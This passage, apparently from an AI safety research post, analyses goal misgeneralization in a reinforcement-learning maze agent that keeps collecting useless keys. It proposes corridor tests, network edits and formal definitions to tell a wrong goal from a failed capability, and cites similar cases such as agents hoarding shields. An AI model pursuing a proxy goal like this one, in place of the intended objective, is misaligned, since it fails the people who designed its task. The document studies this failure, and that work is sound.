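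The pseudocode doesn't specify how to "take a step towards" an object, which is the hardest part of the task. This is easy in a corridor, but in a maze the nearest key may be behind a wall, and the agent has to find a way round. Langosco and colleagues' agent did this in mazes it had never seen. A natural conclusion is that it was trying to reach the keys.

A fixed procedure can also find a route to a key. It gives every square with a key the number 0, the open squares next to those 1, the open squares next to those 2, and so on, until every reachable square has a number. An agent that always steps onto a neighbouring square with a lower number will take a shortest route to the nearest key. Each number depends only on the numbers next to it, and a convolutional network is well suited to such local calculations, though its depth limits how far they can spread in one pass. The procedure works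 without estimating what a key is worth or comparing keys with chests.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for distinguishing goal-directed agents from "devices", which are fixed rules that map observations to actions. The test compares how probable the observed path is under each. They applied it in a 20 × 20 grid world to paths that led to where the goal used to be, and it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. But a device in this test observed only what kind of square it was facing. Devices that could follow the numbers described above could have fitted such paths much better. The researchers didn't apply the test to keys and chests, where the result would also depend on which rules they allowed.

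### Rule or desire

If the agent finds its way to keys in every maze, "it follows a rule for reaching keys" and "it wants keys" may seem to differ only in wording. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a similar problem, comparing its slogan to calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction executor and not a maximizer of its expected position. Deep Blue executed instructions, but those instructions had it evaluate positions and choose moves accordingly. The maze agent's rule could likewise include evaluating keys, so showing that the agent follows a rule doesn't show that it has no goal.

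Tooby and Cosmides (1990) describe a goal-seeking system as a feedback mechanism that regulates behaviour to bring about an internally represented state of the world. The number procedure is a borderline case. It marks where the keys are and guides the agent to them, but it doesn't represent holding a key, or having collected them all, as a state to bring about. A more useful question is what the agent would do when following the rule and valuing keys lead to different moves.

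Making the agent choose between a nearby chest and a distant key would be more informative than removing the chests, since without chests an agent that wants keys and an agent that follows the key-first rule would both go on collecting keys. Suppose the agent holds a key, with a closed chest one step to its left and a spare key 30 steps to its right. An agent following the key-first rule would go right. An agent that values both keys and chests should open the chest first, because that delays the key by only two steps, whereas fetching the key first delays the chest by 60. With the training discount, and if the episode continues after the chest opens, an agent that values both should go right only if it values a key about 30 times as much as a chest. An agent that valued only keys would also go right, but it would have no reason to walk back to the last chest afterwards, which the trained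 agent usually did.

The order in which the agent collects keys could also differ. If one key lies 3 steps to the left and others lie 4, 5, 6 and 7 steps to the right, an agent following the rule goes left and reaches the keys at steps 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13. An agent that wanted keys and planned well would go right first and reach them at steps 4, 5, 6, 7 and 17, on average two steps sooner. Going left would be weaker evidence for the rule, because an agent that wanted keys but planned poorly might do the same.

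If a prediction fails, defenders of the heuristic reading could add an exception to the rule, such as "open a chest first if it is very close". A rule with a few exceptions would still be a habit. But if, across many different layouts, the agent turned aside for chests at just the distances that a fixed value for each object would predict, it would be simpler to say that it weighs keys against chests. Heuristic and desire may therefore differ only in degree, and the heuristic reading is easiest to test if its defenders state their rule in advance.

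## Observations that would tell the three readings apart

More play on key-rich levels can't distinguish the three readings, so a useful test level is one where they lead to different moves. The table lists four such levels. It separates the two versions of the terminal-desire reading and uses one specific version of each of the other two readings. The wrong-plan agent wants chests but always finishes collecting the keys first, and the heuristic agent goes to the nearest key or, if it sees none, to the nearest chest.

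| Test level | Values keys only | Values keys and chests | Wrong plan | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys but no chests | Collects every key | Collects every key | Has no reason to collect any | Collects every key |
| The agent holds a key, with a chest beside it and a spare key far away | Fetches the key and has no reason to return | Opens the chest, then fetches the key | Fetches the key, then opens the chest | Fetches the key, then opens the chest |
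| The same, with the spare key at growing distances | Fetches the key at every distance | Fetches a near key first, but opens the chest first once the key is far enough away | Fetches the key first at every distance | Fetches the key first at every distance |
| The agent holds the last key, a chest is still closed, and the inventory icons are hidden | Has no reason to go to the chest | Has no reason to go to the chest, since it seems to hold no key | Has no reason to go to the chest, since it seems to hold no key | Goes to the chest |

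In a level without chests, leaving the keys alone would be much stronger evidence for the wrong-plan reading than collecting them would be against it, provided the agent could still find its way around. Every training picture contained closed chests, so the network never had to check whether there were any. An agent that collected keys only to open chests might therefore go on collecting them when there were none. A chest sealed behind walls would make a useful variant, because the picture would look more like the ones from training.

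Hiding the inventory icons tests whether the agent uses its inventory. The agent has no memory, so in the original game the icons are its only sign that it is holding a key. The test runs the same level with and without icons. If the agent walks just as directly to the chest in both, it isn't checking whether it can open the chest. The ordinary training levels may already contain a version of this test. Once the agent has used its last key there, half the chests are still closed, and the key-first rule would send it to the nearest one even though it has no key.

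The third level needs a baseline, since an agent can step on a key by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* measured one by placing an object that the agent couldn't see in a small maze. The agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to something else. The same could be done with keys, and only pickups above the rate measured this way would count as evidence that the agent was going after them.

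### A corridor with one chest

The choice between a chest and spare keys is easiest to calculate in a corridor. Suppose the agent starts at S with one key. The only chest is 2 steps to the left, and keys lie 3, 6 and 9 steps to the right. Opening the chest does not end the episode.

```
C . S . . K . . K . . K
```

The agent can go left first, or collect all three keys and then walk back. With the training discount of 0.999 per step, the two routes earn the following.

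| Route | Chest opened at step | Keys collected at steps | Reward for chests only | Equal reward for keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest first | 2 | 7, 10, 13 | 0.998 | 3.968 |
| Keys first | 20 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.980 | 3.962 |

A perfect chest-opener goes left, and so does an agent that values a key exactly as much as a chest, because going left delays each key by only 4 steps, while going right delays the chest by 18. If the trained agent saved the chest for last, that would count against the version of the terminal-desire reading in which the agent values keys and chests equally.

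It wouldn't count against an agent that values keys more. Let *v* be the value of a key when a chest is worth 1. Suppose that the chest is *a* steps to the left and that *n* keys lie to the right, the furthest of them *b* steps away. Going right first delays the chest by 2*b* steps, and going left first delays each key by 2*a*. Over short distances the discount is nearly proportional to the delay, so going right first is better when

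*v* > *b* / (*na*).

Here the threshold is 9 / (3 × 2), or 1.5. Moving the chest to 1 step away raises it to 3, and moving the chest to 3 steps away lowers it to 1. An agent that values a key as much as two chests should go left when the chest is 1 step away and right when it is 2 or 3 steps away. By varying the distances, a researcher could find the point where the agent switches direction and so estimate *v*.

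A similar *v* in every corridor would suggest that the agent weighs keys against chests. If the agent went right no matter how far away the keys were, a rule or a fixed order would describe its behavior better. The corridor can't be used to distinguish between those two, since the agent would go right and then back to the chest under either one.

A single wrong turn in this corridor would be weak evidence, though. For an agent that values keys and chests equally, the two routes differ in value by only 0.006 out of nearly 4, and training is unlikely to have made the policy sensitive to such a small difference. If the keys were at 30, 35 and 40 steps instead, chest first would be better by about 0.065. Keys first would then be the better route only for an agent that valued a key more than six times as much as a chest.

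All this assumes that the episode continues after the chest opens. The version of the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would need a different ending rule for this test, because otherwise even a slight preference for keys would send the agent to the right.

### The keys in the corner of the screen

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally tries to collect the icons of keys it already holds. This gets it neither keys nor chests, so it is better evidence of what the agent responds to than of how badly it wants keys. The agent seems to respond at least partly to the look of a key.

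This is plausible because convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole picture, so a filter that responds to a key in the maze will tend to respond to a similar shape or colour in the corner. The picture is also coarse. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, which started from the team's code for the yellow-line maze, reports that the program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In that maze, the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time. The same study found that agents recognized their goal largely through a single colour channel. If the keys-and-chests agent identifies keys by a few pixels of the right colour, it could easily mistake an icon for a key.

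Training would have penalized chasing the icons all the time, which would explain why the agent doesn't do it. But the test levels may have strengthened the pull of the icons. If the training levels had 4 keys, for example, the agent never saw more than 4 icons, but a test level with 8 keys could show it 8. The longest rows of icons would also appear just when there were no keys left in the maze to draw the agent away. It would be easy to check whether the agent gets stuck more often when it holds more keys.

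The agent stays stuck partly because it has no memory. It can't remember that it has already tried and failed to pick up the picture of a key, and at the edge of the maze it sees nearly the same thing at every step, so it keeps favouring the same moves.

All this fits each reading if the agent is making a perceptual error. It could be mistaking the icon for a key worth having, for one more key to fetch before the chests, or for the trigger of its rule. The behaviour fits slightly less well with the version in which the agent values both keys and chests, because a chest it could open should draw it away from the corner, but a strong enough attraction to the icons would also explain why it stays.

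Altering the display would at least test the perceptual explanation. If the icons were moved to the bottom left, an agent that followed them would be responding to the icons, while one that kept visiting the top right would be responding to the place. Replacing each icon with a plain grey square would remove the look of a key but still show how many keys the agent holds. Any resulting change in the agent's trips to the corner would be little evidence of why it collects real keys.

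### Barnett's two players

Barnett's own test was to compare the trained agent with two hand-written players, a perfect key-collector and a perfect chest-opener. He thought that if the agent looked more like the key-collector, this would be striking evidence that it had learned the wrong objective.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison, including Langosco and colleagues. The exact solver in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* could serve as the chest-opener, since its best sequence would give a route to compare with the agent's. The team built no matching key-collector, but one would not be hard to write, because ten keys can be visited in about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can search easily.

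Two players would still be too few. In another corridor, the agent would again already have one key, and the episode would continue after the chest opens.

```
K . . . . S . . . K K K K . C
```

One key is 5 steps to the left. Four more are 4 to 7 steps to the right, and the chest is 9 steps to the right. Five different players would each take a different route.

| Player | Route | Chest opened at step | Last key collected at step |
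|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chest-opener | Right to the chest | 9 | 7 (leaves the key on the left) |
| Perfect key-collector | Right through four keys, then left | Never | 19 |
| Values keys and chests equally | Right to the chest, then left | 9 | 23 |
| Collects all keys, then opens the chest, as quickly as possible | Left to one key, then right to the chest | 19 | 17 |
| Nearest key, otherwise nearest chest | Right through four keys, left to the fifth, back to the chest | 33 | 19 |

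Barnett's comparison would give misleading answers here. The player that follows the nearest-key rule makes the same moves as the perfect key-collector for 19 steps, so it would look like an agent that wants keys. The player that wants only the chest, but collects all the keys first, resembles neither of Barnett's players. It begins by walking left, away from the chest and most of the keys, because taking the left-hand key first lets it finish near the chest.

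A better comparison would include all five players and many layouts, and would test which player's moves best predict the agent's. Even then, some pairs of players would be hard to tell apart. An agent that valued a key at more than about six chests would take the same route through this corridor as the nearest-key rule. A wrong-plan agent that ignores where it will finish may match the nearest-key rule move for move in every level, and telling them apart would then require looking inside the network.

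### What the critic makes of a spare key

The 2022 paper's work on CoinRun is a good model for answering such a question. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic had learned to value the coin or the end of the level, which always went together in training. On 950 images with and without a coin, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

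The same method would work on a spare key. An experimenter could erase one spare key from a picture of a key-rich level and measure how far the critic's estimate falls. The spare key can't earn any reward, so a correct estimate shouldn't fall at all. A critic that had learned to count keys would lower its estimate by nearly the value of a chest.

The team normalized rewards in training, so the critic's value estimates aren't in units of chests. A researcher could set the scale by erasing a key from a key-poor level, where each key is worth one chest, and measuring how far the estimate falls. If erasing a spare key lowered the estimate by about as much, the critic would be assigning spare keys about the same value as useful ones. If it had almost no effect, the critic would have learned how keys relate to chests, which would undermine the main account of how keys could have acquired a value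 of their own.

Even if the critic overvalued keys, that wouldn't mean the policy wanted them. The two clearly diverged in CoinRun, when the team made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by those estimates would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far.

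This test also shows how to choose between two descriptions of a policy. "Go right" and "go to the wall" predicted the same moves in every ordinary level, so the researchers changed the game to make the predictions differ. For keys and chests, one could put the agent between a chest and a spare key and compare the direction it takes with the critic's estimates for the squares on either side. If its moves followed the estimates across many layouts, that would suggest the policy and the critic had learned similar values. If it went for the key even where the critic rated the chest side higher, the explanation would need only the policy's tendency to go for keys, not the critic's estimates of their value.

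### Looking inside maze agents

Mini and colleagues studied a related maze agent in more detail. The agent came from the 2022 paper and had always found cheese near the top right corner in training. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and tried to predict which way it would go. Using three distances, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

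One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when that line was short, even after allowing for the number of steps it would have to walk. If keys affect the keys-and-chests agent in the same way, a spare key just behind a wall might attract it even when the walk there is long. The agent could then seem to value keys inconsistently when it was only misjudging distances. This is a good reason to begin with straight corridors, where the two distances are equal.

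To test whether the 11 channels they had linked to the cheese affected the agent's moves, the team also replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

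In the five-player corridor, removing the chest from the network's activity in this way would take away a planning agent's reason to start on the left. An agent following the nearest-key rule would go right with or without the edit.

The closest work to the keys-and-chests experiment is on Heist, the game that the team adapted. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town about an agent trained with PPO on the original game. That agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researcher then put it in a maze with no locks, where the three keys and the gem were each in a separate arm. The agent no longer needed the keys and could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

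This is a second case of an agent fetching keys after they have stopped being useful, in a different game and with a smaller network. The fixed order suggests a routine learned in training, which would begin with the blue key. An agent that simply liked keys would have no obvious reason to prefer the blue one. But the agent could also have come to value the blue key most, so the order alone isn't enough to tell a routine from a desire.

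The researcher's findings inside the network fit a routine somewhat better. The same channels responded to all four objects, but their average activity differed for each. Strongly negative activity marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and it faded as the agent collected each object. When the researcher added a constant to all the activity in one layer, making it resemble activity from later in the game, the agent skipped the blue key and went for the green one in up to 94% of trials. Subtracting a constant sent the agent to the red key in at most 52% of trials.

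In another experiment, the researcher set the activity in chosen regions of the maze to zero. In every trial, the agent avoided those regions and went to the one left untouched. Zeroing a set of 13 of the layer's 32 channels had this effect whichever object was in the region. The signal therefore seems to mark where to go next rather than how much an object is worth. Calling this a routine is still an interpretation, since an agent with values would also need some way to mark its next destination.

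The results also call for caution because most of them come from one saved version of one small network. The added constants push the network's activity outside its normal range, so they may redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't use in ordinary play, according to the thesis summary. The method also depends on having several possible targets. *Searching for Goals*, a study of an agent in the game Craftax, notes that redirecting an agent in this way isn't feasible in Sokoban, where other researchers have found internal plans.

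Keys and chests has several targets, so the Heist experiments suggest what to look for. A researcher could record the network's activity through a key-rich level, look for a shift when the agent turns from keys to chests, and then test what produces it. If the shift depends only on whether any keys are left in the maze, the network is doing what the key-first rule describes. If adding or removing chests also changes the shift while the keys stay the same, the agent relates the keys to the chests in some way, as the wrong-plan reading requires.

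The search might not find separate channels for keys and chests. The cheese agent had channels devoted to its goal, but the Heist agent used the same channels for every object. The thesis also reports results from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a larger set of features meant to have one meaning each. These features were also shared across objects, which suggests that the sharing wasn't just a by-product of representing many signals in few channels.

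Test results from one agent might not hold for another. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, one agent out of 512 trained by the same procedure strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Some keys-and-chests agents might likewise follow a rule while others weigh keys against chests, so finding out which reading is generally right would require running the corridor tests on many separately trained agents.

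## Whether this is a wrong goal or a failed capability

Even with all these test results, researchers would need a definition to decide whether the agent has a wrong goal or lacks a capability. Two groups published definitions in 2022, and the same behaviour can be classified differently under each.

### Goal-seekers against fixed rules

Langosco and colleagues based their definition on the test mentioned earlier, which Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). In this test, an observer describes a system either as an agent with a goal or as a device that follows a fixed rule. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

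To compare the two descriptions, the observer lists possible goals *R* and possible rules *d*, gives each a prior weight η, and works out how probable each list makes the observed path τ:

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*_dev(τ | *d*) η_dev(*d*)

According to Definition 2.1 of the 2022 paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ), on average, for the paths it takes in the test. If the reward is low and the rules predict the paths better, it is a capability failure.

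The team calculated these quantities only for a simple 20 × 20 grid world, using paths generated by a script instead of a trained network. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
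| Random steps, unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal has moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four as the team intended, but the capability failure was an easy case. The script took up to 50 random steps in four directions. Pure guessing on 50 such steps would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so the rules won without predicting anything. An agent that finds its way to every key and then takes too many is much harder to classify.

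### Applying the test to each reading

The definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be. An agent that opens every chest late still earns the full undiscounted reward, so it might not meet the condition. If its reward does count as low, the verdict depends on which goals and rules the observer puts on the lists.

If the agent values keys for their own sake, the observer's list of possible goals needs to include one that does too. In the grid world, each goal was to reach one particular square, which doesn't describe an agent that collects eight keys in turn. Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to switch goals along the way, but Langosco and colleagues left this out. If the list included a goal such as "two points per key and one per chest", valuing keys for their own sake would probably count as goal misgeneralization.

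The grid-world calculation could also infer the wrong goal for an agent that wants only chests but plans badly. In the corridor from the previous section, the agent holds a key, the chest is 2 steps to the left, and spare keys lie 3, 6 and 9 steps to the right. An agent that always finishes collecting keys first walks 9 steps right and then 11 steps left. The calculation assumes that an agent takes the best step for its goal except for occasional random slips. For the goal "open the chest", 9 of the 20 steps are slips. For "two points per key and one per chest", none are. If both goals start with equal weight, the second comes out about 168,000 times as probable, even if the agent wanted only the chest. This happens because the calculation doesn't allow for systematic planning errors, so it attributes the detour to a different goal.

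Langosco and colleagues mention another way to set *p*_agt(τ | *R*), which is to train agents on *R* and see how often they take the path τ. If that training used key-poor mazes, we would expect agents rewarded for chests to collect spare keys, as they did in the experiment. The observer could then conclude that the agent's goal was to open chests after all. The team say this version is intractable in practice.

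If the agent follows the key-first rule, the result depends on whether the observer's list includes that rule, which it couldn't in the grid world. If the observer adds the rule, it predicts all 20 steps in the corridor as well as the key-loving goal does, so the prior weights determine which is more probable. With 10 goals and 1,000 rules, all equally weighted within their own list, the goal is 100 times as probable as the rule. With 1,000 goals and 10 rules, the odds are reversed. Adding levels where both predict the same steps would not change the odds in either case.

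Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the observer. One of their proposals is to give shorter descriptions more weight, but "collect keys" and "go to the nearest key" are about equally short, much like the two descriptions of the thermostat. They also note that a long enough rule can contain a planner, so any agent can be described as a device with a somewhat longer description. A network isn't necessarily a device just because it does no planning. They point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win" is still a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

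Adding more goals to the list can also cause problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural definitions are too permissive without further conditions, because any agent would count as pursuing anything it cannot influence. A mouse that can't reach any cheese does as well by wandering about as by trying to get it. Likewise, no route collects the key icons in the corner of the screen, so a reward for collecting them would make every route equally good and would not explain why the agent stays in the corner.

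### A definition based on quick tuning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by how well a model does a task with and without tuning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after little tuning compared with learning from scratch, such as further training on a small amount of data. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning.

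For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. If the model isn't capable of the intended goal, Shah and colleagues call the failure one of capability. They describe their definition of capability as provisional. For their examples, they also required that the model visibly keep its skills and score near the maximum on some non-trivial task, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

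An agent that follows a habit can still qualify as having a wrong goal, because the model need not represent the goal or want anything. In one example, researchers prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked sums, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask for the value of 6 before answering. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question. Asking questions had been useful only as a means, like fetching keys, and the behaviour could easily be called a habit.

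Applying the definition to keys and chests would mean taking an agent trained on key-poor mazes, training it briefly on key-rich ones, and comparing its progress with that of a new network. The 10% threshold found in the re-creation can't replace this experiment, because those agents trained on a fixed mixture from the start. The trained agent would probably improve much faster than a new network, since it can already find its way around, pick up keys and open chests. It would then count as capable on all three readings, even if it couldn't tell when it held enough keys. That may seem odd to someone who thinks the agent wanted chests but failed the test because it couldn't count.

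The episodes in which the agent chases its inventory icons are harder to call goal misgeneralization, because there is no obvious task that the agent does well in them. Shah and colleagues give a similar example of a capability failure, in which an agent got stuck near the top of the map after they flipped its view of its surroundings upside down.

### The agent that kept gathering shields

One of their experiments closely resembles keys and chests. An agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it while it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent can carry up to ten shields and never earns a point for picking one up.

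The team trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible throughout a short episode. Later in a longer episode, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, which makes further shields useless.

The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. For each episode length, the team trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes.

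These measurements are better than those Langosco and colleagues report for keys and chests. The random agent shows how many shields an agent picks up by accident, and the agents trained on longer episodes show that the network can learn the intended behaviour. The agent's judgment is also easier, because it only has to detect that no monsters are left, whereas the maze agent has to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of closed chests. A failure to count is therefore a less plausible explanation for collecting useless shields than for collecting useless keys.

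The experiment leaves all three kinds of explanation open. The agent might value shields, prepare for monsters that no longer exist, or go to shields out of habit. Shah and colleagues place the agent in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields to apples and preferring them only when monsters are around. They describe its goal as collecting apples and shields. This description is loose because an observer can adjust the weight given to each object until the goal fits the behaviour.

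### What was the task?

Both definitions compare the agent's behaviour with an intended goal, which can be stated in several ways for keys and chests. The table assumes that the agent usually opens every chest eventually, as the 2022 paper's description suggests.

| Intended task | What the agent does in key-rich levels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open the chests | Usually opens them all | Mostly a success |
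| Open the chests quickly | Collects useless keys first | Wrong goal, if a little tuning would make it quick |
| Manage keys and chests well | Doesn't stop when it has enough keys | Most naturally a failed capability, since knowing when to stop is part of the task |

The reward function supports the plainest description of the goal, though the training discount adds a mild preference for speed. The reward has no term for managing keys, but opening chests efficiently requires it.

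Later papers distinguish wrong goals from failed capabilities in different ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the experiment as goal misgeneralization and describes it as "instrumental goal confusion". *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, treats forming goals as a capability, which fails when a model turns its larger objective into the wrong local target, such as a simpler proxy. An agent that wants to open chests but keeps choosing "get another key" as its next step would fit that description.

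*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the split between capability (how well an agent reaches its targets) and goal (whether they are the right targets) as a sensible abstraction for behaviour. But it adds that judging a proposed target depends partly on capability, since the agent has to understand whether and how it could reach that target. Correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable can therefore reduce both kinds of failure. The agent that tries to collect its own inventory icons seems to have such a false belief.

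*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a more practical check, which counts low reward on distinguishing levels as goal misgeneralization if the agent still does well on ordinary levels and scores well on the proxy. This rules out an agent that has stopped functioning. It doesn't separate the three readings, because an agent that wants keys, one that overprepares and one that follows the key-first rule would all collect plenty of keys.

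### What new mazes can settle

Many goals can fit the same actions, which is a long-studied difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the problem in two. Some reward functions differ only in their units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what an optimal agent does, so no experiment can tell these versions apart, and there is no need to. Other reward functions would lead to different behaviour, but only in situations where the observer hasn't yet seen the agent. Observing the agent in new environments can remove this second kind of ambiguity.

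In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always walks to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square *y* a little. The observer can move the walls to find out which. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, it must value *y*, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with full control over where each action leads can recover the whole reward function to any chosen precision, apart from its units. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it choices between pairs of states. Then, for each other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With *d* states and a permitted error ε, the number of environments needed grows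 only as log(*d*/ε).

This result applies most directly to the two versions of the terminal-desire reading, in which the agent values either keys alone or both keys and chests. Testing the agent in corridors of different lengths can show which version is right and how many chests a key is worth to it. Langosco and colleagues make the same connection for training, where an agent may never meet a situation in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour.

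The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward in every environment. It also excludes an agent that values everything equally. Any behaviour is optimal for that agent, including the key-first rule, so no number of mazes can rule out such an agent. New mazes can refute a particular rule, such as always going to the nearest key, but not the general idea that the agent follows some rule and wants nothing.

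### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The assumption of optimal behaviour is false by definition if the agent plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how to infer preferences without that assumption. They focus on human preferences, but the basic argument applies to any policy. They split a policy π into a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns rewards into behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

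Different combinations of reward and planner can produce the same behavior, which is the general form of the objection that bad planning can explain away any behavior. The maze agent could have a reward for chests and a planner that always collects the keys first, or a reward for both keys and chests and a planner suited to it. It could also have no reward at all and a planner that just outputs the key-first rule, which is close to the heuristic reading. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so testing it in more mazes would add no information.

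"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify what an agent wants. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, and once a program does that, attaching an empty reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever move the policy makes, takes very little extra code, so these empty explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the length almost unchanged, so an agent that wants to leave chests closed, and reliably does what is worst for that aim, is about as simple as one that wants to open them.

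The further claim that sensible explanations are much more complex than empty ones relies on the many peculiar biases humans have. It applies less to the maze, because "wants chests, but collects all the keys first" is already short. Even so, the explanations differ so little in length that the choice of programming language could change which is shortest. Simplicity is therefore a poor way to choose between the wrong-plan reading and either of the other two.

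Assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from the observations can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. In the maze, one could assume that an agent good at finding routes is also good at deciding what to fetch. Collecting useless keys would then suggest that the agent wants keys. One could instead assume that training leaves errors in place when they don't lower the training reward. That would favour the wrong-plan reading, since the agent never needed to know when it had enough keys. The predictions in the previous section's table also depend on such assumptions, because each column fixes a particular way of planning.

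Evidence from inside the agent can also help distinguish a wrong goal from a failed capability. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, while Bob bets as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. The action is the same, but a program for the first Alice would estimate her chances from the cards, and a program for the second would use Bob's behaviour.

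The edits to the network suggested in earlier sections could reveal the same kind of difference in the maze agent. Armstrong and Mindermann add the condition that the parts of the program must mean what they seem to mean. A signal that looks like "enough keys" might only track how crowded the maze is, so a researcher would have to check what the signal responds to before using it to decide what the agent wants.
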